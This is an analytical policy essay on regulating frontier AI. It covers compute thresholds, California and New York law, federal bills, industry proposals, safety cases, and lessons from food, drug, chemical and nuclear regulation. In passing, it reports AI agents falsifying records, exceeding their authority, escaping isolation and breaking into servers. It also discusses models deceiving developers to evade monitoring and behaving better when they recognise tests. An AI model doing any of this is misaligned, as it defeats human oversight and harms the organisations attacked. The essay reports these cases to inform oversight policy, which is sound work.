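A given amount of compute, however, yields more capable models as developers improve their methods, whereas a tonne of chlorine will be as poisonous in ten years as it is now. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.3 × 10^25 in two years, and would fall outside SB 53 despite being just as capable.

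Training compute also doesn't measure what a model learned. Newsom objected in his veto that a small, specialised model could be as dangerous as a large one, and a model trained on virus genomes might be an example. Training compute also excludes the computing a model does in use, so a user who lets a model reason for hours may get much more from it than its training would suggest. The threshold can cover harmless models too, though this matters less while the duties are mostly paperwork.

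Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and wanted governments to be able to change both the number and what is measured. The Commission can amend the EU threshold without a new act of the European Parliament. In California, a state department must recommend updates every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### Testing and internal use before release

Many of the worst incidents so far happened during tests. Stijn Huijts, a competition lawyer, points out that the EU AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a model reaches the market. The Act might therefore not apply to a serious accident with a model that a company never intended to sell.

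California's law covers more of this period. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that a developer's framework must explain how it governs internal use and protects unreleased models from theft. The developer also sends the Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. New York has the same framework requirement.

But the state laws might not require a company to report something like the Hugging Face breach. New York's definition of a critical safety incident, which closely follows California's, includes loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Nobody was physically hurt in July, and nothing suggests $1 billion of damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring,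 but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did falsify some of their records, but lawyers could dispute whether that was enough to meet the definition.

This gap is serious because incidents without casualties may be precursors that regulators need to count. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed that developers report loss of control over autonomous agents and failures of critical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Defining incidents by what an agent did would be more useful than defining them by whether anyone was injured.

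### The federal bills

Congress has not passed a law of this kind. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them, and SB 53 remains in force.

The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, which would also set its threshold at 10^26 operations. It would require audits and incident reports, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". That is a high standard of evidence, and the Secretary probably could not have met it for Astra, which OpenAI restricted in August because the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

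As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits, transparency and incident reporting. One of its two authors, Lori Trahan, has been rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Trump can still veto their bills.

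Senators have been negotiating a separate draft. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

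The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will each check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee will oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Companies can therefore meet its terms with tests of very different difficulty.

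Dave Karpf, who studies the technology industry's politics, had objected to this kind of arrangement two weeks earlier in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A rule can be right even if a company has an interest in it, but that interest is a good reason to have somebody else enforce the rule.

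The accord's main advantage is speed. SB 53 came into force more than a year after its predecessor was vetoed, while companies can appoint an auditor much sooner. The accord's weakness is that no one can penalise a company for dismissing an auditor whose findings it dislikes.

### Amodei's proposals for a law

Amodei had already called in June for mandatory testing covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down so that safety work could keep up.

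On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers and governments can change the odds. The same is true of chemical plants, but regulators still need to know roughly how dangerous a plant is as its owner runs it now.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his five proposals in detail:

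- Developers would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as at release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access similar to an employee's, much as supervisors do at banks.
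- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work.
- A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and a model could not pass one without a matching improvement in safety.

These proposals would fill several gaps in current law, particularly on internal use. Amodei prefers thresholds based on capability rather than compute. Such thresholds would still cover models that reach the same capability with less compute, but he proposes no values for them. He also wants states to remain free to set stricter rules.

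Anthropic says it has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if not satisfied with its safety work by January. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks brings about as much progress as twelve weeks did last year.

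Outsiders cannot easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the original date and only it will decide when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic's October stock-market filing had also disclosed a delay of more than a month, and the author accepts that something probably did move, since false statements to investors carry legal risk. But Anthropic has not said what evidence would end the delay, so nobody else can tell in January whether it should end.

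Some lawmakers want to go much further. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would also pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

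### OpenAI's proposed limits

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* hours after Amodei's essay. They proposed "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which developers could raise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argued that people might not be able to control an AI they could not understand, even if it had the right goals. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

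To measure capability, they suggested using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a passage has *n* tokens and the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*ᵢ each time, then

perplexity = e^(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10. At 20%, the perplexity is 5, and a lower perplexity is better.

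Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it measures the result of training rather than the amount of computation used. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Perplexity is a particularly poor measure of the danger from agents, since much of their skill comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards completing tasks rather than predicting text.

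Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They want developers to agree on standards, whereas Amodei wants governments to impose them. They complain that OpenAI paused work in September without knowing whether its rivals were equally careful, which is a good argument for Amodei's approach.

### What a safety case for a frontier model would contain

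Requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards is close to requiring a safety case. Marie Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), proposed that both companies and governments use safety cases. Each would state the model and uses it covers, the level of safety the developer claims, and the argument and evidence for that claim.

Suppose a developer claims that an agent will not break into outside computers during six months of public use. The developer could support this claim with three main arguments.

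| Argument | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is not able to do it | It fails realistic hacking tests | Users may give it better tools or more time |
| Safeguards would stop it | Testers try and fail to get past the controls | The agent or an attacker may find a new flaw |
| The agent would not try | It stays within its limits in many different tests | It may behave better because it recognises a test |

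The argument from inability is the easiest to support, but it stops being valid as models improve. OpenAI can no longer use it for Astra's cyber capabilities and has to rely on safeguards and the model's behaviour. In a good safety case, the developer would therefore also specify which new test result or incident would invalidate the case, and would check for common-cause failures among the safeguards.

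The EU's Code of Practice already requires much of this in the report a developer sends before release. California and New York require developers to describe their methods and results but not to prove that a model is safe enough. OpenAI's essay would require that proof but doesn't say who would judge the evidence. Under Amodei's plan, a regulator could reject the evidence and stop the model, as HSE can refuse to let an oil platform operate.

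## Which regulatory methods transfer to advanced AI

AI developers and lawmakers have borrowed several methods from older industries. Capability thresholds work much like the tonnage thresholds in EU chemical law, and safety cases come from nuclear power. Whether these methods suit AI depends on why they worked or failed in those industries.

| Case | What people knew | What stood in for frequency | Evidence needed to act | Who had to prove what | Outcome |
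|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism in cans | Heat kills spores at a known rate | Twelve tenfold reductions in spores | Past deaths from canned food | Canner: each batch had its full cook | Outbreaks from commercial cans became very rare |
| Listeria (EU) | It grows in chilled food and kills vulnerable people | Cells per gram | Known illness and an estimated link between dose and risk | Producer: the count stays at or below 100, or the food meets a stricter limit | Unclear, since many other factors affect the number of cases |
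| Virginiamycin (EU) | Farm use selects resistant bacteria, whose genes can move | No number, only evidence for separate steps | More than conjecture, less than proof | Authorities: an objective basis for believing in a risk | Resistance fell in chickens, with little sign of benefit to patients |
| BSE | Feed spread it among cattle, and harm to people seemed unlikely | Type of tissue, later the age of the animal | Comparison with a sheep disease | Government: reasons for its own restrictions | 178 deaths, after poor enforcement |
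| Chemical plants (EU) | How tanks leak and vapour explodes | Tonnes stored | Accidents at other sites | Operator: it has taken all necessary measures | About 30 major accidents a year at 12,000 sites |
| Nuclear power | How a core melts | Failure rates of parts | A credible accident sequence | Operator: a safety case (in Britain) | Three accidents when the first full calculation implied one |
| AI developers | How models could help attackers and how agents overreach | Capability test scores | The developer cannot rule the danger out | Developer, which judges its own evidence | Agents have broken into real companies, but no catastrophe |
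| AI laws | Much the same | Training compute | Prediction and tests | EU: developer must justify release. California: developer must disclose | Too early to judge |

All of these regulators acted before they knew how often the harm would occur. Most of them chose something they could measure before anyone got hurt, such as cooking time or tonnes of chlorine, and based duties on it. The EU had no such measure for virginiamycin, because nobody could name a dose that would not spread resistance, and it banned the drug from feed.

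Operators who bore the burden of proof usually had to show something specific, such as a canner's temperature records.

The cases differ in how much harm had occurred before regulators acted. Canners and chemical companies faced stricter rules after people had died. The EU banned virginiamycin, and Britain banned cattle offal from food, before anyone had found a human victim. Implementation also varied, and Britain enforced its offal ban badly.

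These cases are too few to show that precaution is usually worthwhile, and they are not a random sample. Disasters and lawsuits leave good records, but hardly anyone documents a restriction on a product that would have been harmless.

Someone who wants to apply the older methods to advanced AI has to defend six premises:

- The mechanism of harm is well enough established.
- Something measurable can stand in for frequency.
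- The measurement is reliable.
- The worst case has a limit.
- Precaution costs less than the harm it prevents.
- Regulators can revise the rules as evidence arrives.

### Is the mechanism well enough established?

The mechanism of harm is clearest for cyberattacks, since AI agents have already broken into real servers. For biological weapons, there is evidence that models improve written plans, but nobody knows how much they help in a laboratory. For loss of control, researchers have seen agents exceed their authority but have not seen one survive a determined attempt to stop it.

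The EU acted on virginiamycin despite similar gaps in the evidence, and the court accepted evidence for separate steps toward harm. The evidence on biological weapons and loss of control is roughly similar in kind. It should also meet the British safety regulator's test of a "plausible causal hypothesis".

Deliberate misuse is harder to model than the older hazards because an attacker searches for the one request that a safeguard misses. If a plant can fail in three equally likely ways, an engineer who removes one of them prevents a third of the accidents. But if a developer closes one of three equally good routes for an attack, the attacker can take another, so the safeguard may prevent nothing. Developers therefore know more about how an attack would happen than about how much their safeguards achieve.

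The list of mechanisms is probably incomplete too. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, warn that regulators of frontier AI would have to consider harms that nobody has imagined. But an incomplete list still justifies acting on the dangers it includes.

### Can anything stand in for frequency?

Lawmakers set thresholds by training compute, while developers set them by capability tests. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, defend thresholds based on compute or cost when the duty they trigger is light. If a law only requires companies to register their largest models, a badly placed threshold mostly makes some of them do unnecessary paperwork.

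Drug regulators base much bigger decisions on substitute measures. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves most or all new drugs in some fields on measures such as tumour growth, which researchers can observe sooner than deaths. Such a measure is trustworthy only if data from earlier patients show that it correlates with survival, and experts still disagree about how strong that correlation is for some measures.

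Nobody can check AI test scores against past catastrophes, because there have been none. Canners know that another 0.21 minutes at full heat kills 90% of the remaining spores, but no comparable figure links a model's test scores to the danger it poses. A model that scores 60% on a virology exam might be twice as dangerous as one that scores 30%, ten times as dangerous, or no more dangerous at all.

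Deciding what to measure is also harder for AI. A drug is the same molecule before and after approval, but customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and either can change what it is able to do. For now, regulators can use a compute or capability threshold to decide which developers to watch, but they cannot use it to estimate how much danger they are accepting, which a limit on *Listeria* roughly allows.

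### How reliable are the tests?

Tests of ability are more reliable than tests of behaviour. A model that completes an attack in a realistic test is able to do so, but one that fails might still succeed with more time or better tools. Errors are therefore likely to be underestimates, and developers can add a safety margin to allow for them. Canners similarly apply twelve tenfold reductions in spores, although about five were probably enough to control them in ordinary food.

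A safety margin is much harder to set for behaviour, because a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Suppose agents act outside their instructions in 0.1% of test runs, and only when they don't recognise the test. If they recognise 80% of tests, they act outside their instructions in 0.5% of the rest. If they recognise 99%, that rate is 10%. A developer who doesn't know what share of tests the agents recognise can't tell whether to multiply the measured rate by five or by a hundred.

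Tests also cover only the situations their designers thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare adversarial testing of AI with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Companies have reasons to hide bad results or not to write them down. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw could help someone win a lawsuit against them. A law can counter this by making the records compulsory, as FDA rules do for canners.

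### Does the worst case have a limit?

A chlorine tank cannot release more than it holds, so American regulators can ask how far a worst-case release could spread without knowing how often tanks fail. The FDA had no such physical limit for virginiamycin, an antibiotic used in livestock, so it set an upper limit on the harm by assuming that every resistant infection came from farms.

Developers can limit some uses of AI. OpenAI allowed only a small group of testers to use Astra for advanced security work, which limited how many people could misuse those abilities. It could also withdraw the testers' access.

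The limit disappears if somebody copies the model. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug on a company's shelf is unlikely to tempt a thief. A stolen AI model, however, works as well for the thief as for its developer. The harm from biological weapons is also harder to bound than the harm from chlorine, because a contagious pathogen multiplies after its release. The most extreme accounts of loss of control over AI involve human extinction.

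A worst case as extreme as "human extinction" gives regulators little guidance because it is the same for every model, whereas the American method distinguishes a large chlorine tank from a small one. Carpenter and Ezell add that imagining the end of the world does not justify the harshest possible restriction, and that planners should also consider how people would respond to a disaster as it developed.

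So this premise fails for the gravest AI risks. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz advised storing less of a dangerous substance, and his advice suggests a partial remedy. A developer can leave hazardous virology out of a model's training data, or give an agent access only to the systems it needs. These measures are imperfect, since users can supply the missing information and agents at OpenAI escaped their isolation.

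### When precaution pays for itself

Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion a year and halves the yearly chance *p* of a $1 trillion loss. The measure is worth its cost on average if

*p* × 0.5 × $1,000 billion > $1 billion

so *p* must be above 0.2% a year, or once in 500 years. In general, if a measure costs *C* a year and removes a share *e* of the chance of a loss *L*, then

break-even chance = *C* / (*e* × *L*)

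A break-even calculation settles the decision when every reasonable estimate is on the same side of the break-even point. If forecasters' estimates of the chance of the loss range from 0.5% to 5% a year, they should all support the measure despite their tenfold disagreement. If their estimates range from 0.01% to 1%, the calculation does not settle the decision. Waiting for more experience would not help, because it would take 1,500 years without a catastrophe to show, by the rule of three, that the chance was below 0.2%.

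British ministers faced the harder situation with BSE, because early forecasts of deaths ranged from far below to far above the number needed to justify their cull of older cattle.

The result also depends heavily on how much the measure costs and how well it works:

| Yearly cost | Share of the chance removed | Break-even chance of a $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50% | 0.2% a year |
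| $1 billion | 5% | 2% a year |
| $20 billion | 50% | 4% a year |
| $20 billion | 5% | 40% a year |

The 50% in the original example is a guess. For AI it may be at least as hard to estimate as *p*, because attackers adapt and competitors may continue without the safeguard. Some critics of regulation conclude that a country that restrains its own developers gives up its lead without making anyone safer.

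*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) rejects that conclusion, partly because early rules tend to spread to other countries. Some evidence supports this. Several governments set up AI safety institutes soon after Britain did, and European drug regulators, once more lenient than the FDA, moved towards its standards. But the drug rules took decades to spread, and a rival AI developer may need only months to catch up.

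The calculation also fails when the loss is practically infinite. If human extinction counts as an unlimited loss, the break-even chance falls to zero and any measure that might help is justified, whatever its drawbacks. The calculation would then support both a worldwide pause, because it might prevent extinction, and opposition to a pause, because pausing might leave the most powerful AI to a reckless government.

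### Does precaution forbid itself?

Sunstein (2003) made a broader version of this objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. He argued that because precautions carry their own risks, a strong precautionary principle forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between, and so "leads in no direction at all".

Drug testing is a common example of a precaution that carries its own risk. Years of trials protect patients from a harmful drug, but if the drug works, some patients die waiting for it. Similarly, a developer who holds back a model that finds software flaws keeps it from criminals, but also from hospitals that could use it to fix their own systems. Sunstein thinks people miss such conflicts because they look at one danger at a time and notice losses more than missed benefits.

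The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, presents the criticism of the principle as a dilemma. The weak version, that uncertainty does not justify inaction, seems too obvious to be useful. The strong version, that any plausible and serious hazard calls for precaution, contradicts itself whenever the precaution poses such a hazard too. Requiring a minimum level of evidence does not solve this, because the evidence that the precaution is harmful may also reach that level.

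The weak precautionary principle is more useful than its critics say, because officials sometimes demand evidence that nobody could have. The US Environmental Protection Agency did this for chemical safety rules that had not yet taken effect.

Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, tried to rescue a stronger version by limiting when it applies. He would use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As Steel reports it, Gardiner's version requires four conditions:

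- Nobody knows anything about the probabilities.
- The precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe.
- The precaution costs very little.
- Any alternative might lead to catastrophe.

This version is consistent, but Clarke (2009) objects in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle* that it covers far fewer cases than supporters of strong precaution want. Steel adds that many other decision rules would recommend the same thing in such easy cases, so those cases provide little guidance for hard ones.

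No current AI proposal meets all four conditions. Incident reporting is cheap but cannot guarantee that a catastrophe won't happen. A worldwide halt to frontier development might come closer but would be extremely expensive.

Steel thinks the solution is proportionality, or fitting the precaution to the danger. His full account also requires a precaution to pass the same test that was used to justify it. If a plausible route to catastrophe is enough to justify restricting an AI model, then a plausible way for the restriction to cause a catastrophe counts against it. Among the precautions that pass, he prefers the cheaper ones.

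This is a good answer to Sunstein, and the break-even calculation can include the same idea. Suppose the $1 billion measure also creates a 0.1% yearly chance of a different $1 trillion loss. That adds $1 billion a year to its expected cost, so the break-even chance doubles to 0.4%. Counting a precaution's own risks makes the precaution harder to justify, but a decision is still possible.

### Can the rules keep up with the models?

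David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course, but they cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Regulators usually respond by acting early and promising to revise the rules later, but they have a poor record of keeping that promise. The EU's interim ban on virginiamycin, for example, became permanent. American drug law also developed slowly, and Carpenter and Ezell trace it from 1906, when the government could act only against drugs already on sale, to 1962, when companies had to prove that new drugs worked.

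AI rules need to be revised much more often. Under EU chemical law, an operator may wait up to five years to review a safety report. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI estimated, developers could reach a given capability after five years with less than a hundredth of the original compute. A compute threshold that lawmakers rarely update must therefore start very low and cover many harmless models, or it will soon miss dangerous ones.

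Developers can change safeguards much faster than lawmakers can change rules. OpenAI, for example, changed the safeguards on Astra in August. Developers can do this only while they run the model on their own computers. Once they publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, they cannot recall the copies.

A developer may never be able to reverse a premature open release, but it can loosen overly cautious restrictions next month. This is a good reason to begin with restricted access and widen it as evidence accumulates. Lawmakers could also give precautionary rules an expiry date, so that officials have to make a case for keeping them.

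### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues divide regulation into two kinds. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a required nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay a ban, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

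They propose 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the United States fully met only one of the 15, by having a government AI institute. California and New York have since adopted several of the others.

Companies object that these duties are burdensome and could lead to harsher ones. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that if the reports persuade lawmakers to go further, the evidence will have served its purpose. The second point is strong, because it would be strange to oppose a reporting rule over what people might learn from it.

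They are less fair to some of their opponents, whose calls for more evidence they compare with tobacco companies' delaying tactics. They note that one article on evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had company ties. Those ties are a reason to check the article's argument, but not to reject it. The article asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies, so its position is quite close to theirs.

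A more basic weakness of process rules is that they help only if the evidence arrives before the harm, and with BSE it did not. A law that requires reports therefore also needs to give somebody the power to act on them.

### Approval before release

Drug regulators use approval regulation, under which a company must test its product and may not sell it until the regulator has accepted the results. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes regulating frontier AI this way and cites drugs and aircraft as fields where the approach has succeeded.

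The main argument for approval is that it changes companies' incentives. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that rich technology companies often treat fines as a running cost, whereas a drug company earns nothing from a new drug until the regulator approves it. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies run more tests than they otherwise would, and try to keep a good reputation with the regulator because they'll need approval for their next drug.

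A regulator has much less influence once a product is on sale. By 2013, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008.

However, drug approval depends on conditions that AI does not yet meet. A trial with 3,000 patients can show that a side effect probably affects fewer than one in 1,000, and doctors know to look for harms such as liver damage. No trial can measure how often a model will contribute to a catastrophe, so an AI regulator would have to rely on capability tests and judgment.

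The regulator would also need many skilled staff. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and Carpenter and Ezell found nothing close to that level of oversight for AI. A model may be obsolete after waiting a year for approval, whereas a drug may still sell for decades. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing.

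Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet but could develop, as they did for drugs, while regulators learn from lighter rules. They admit that this gradual approach has a serious flaw, because the worst AI harms might occur before regulators have finished learning.

The United States came close to approval regulation in 2026 without passing a law. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, even inside the US. Anthropic could not enforce the restriction, so it shut the models down, and Fable stayed unavailable for weeks. Cato objects that officials relied on verbal evidence and never published a standard for what counted as safe.

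Cato opposes an FDA for AI, which it expects to be slow and open to political abuse. But it concedes that a formal process would at least provide written reasons, a right of appeal and oversight by Congress. The concession is somewhat more persuasive because Cato opposes licensing. If governments are going to block models anyway, they should do it under a law with published criteria. The case for requiring approval is strongest for cyber capabilities, because tests can demonstrate the dangerous ability fairly directly.

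### Resilience instead of restriction

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should concentrate on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. They argue that restrictions on AI models will not last. Nuclear controls work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, governments would need ever stricter controls on what people may publish and use.

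They support this with the history of computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws far faster than people can. Defenders used the same programs and had better access to their own systems, so the tools became a normal part of defence. The US government also tried to restrict encryption because criminals might use it, but later dropped most of those controls. Encryption now protects online banking.

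For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan would intervene in the later steps of an attack. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders more carefully, and governments could track dangerous materials. These measures work whether an attacker got help from AI, a textbook or a colleague.

Measures with other benefits are also easier to justify when nobody knows the frequency of AI catastrophes. Suppose a $1 billion programme would prevent $600 million a year of harm unrelated to AI. Its reduction in AI risk then needs to be worth only the remaining $400 million, so the break-even chance in the earlier example falls from 0.2% to 0.08% a year.

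Resilience is a less convincing strategy against a harm that spreads faster than people can respond. Computer security improved partly because defenders survived many attacks and learned from them, but a society might not get the chance to do the same after an engineered pandemic. Hospitals and small government agencies also repair their systems slowly. A restriction that delays attackers by a few months could be valuable if defenders use the time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this reasoning for pre-release tests that give defenders time to prepare.

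They also admit that resilience requires many agencies to legislate, spend money and work together, which the US federal government does not do well. The executive branch can block one company's model with a single decision, but protecting every hospital and power grid takes years of routine administrative work.
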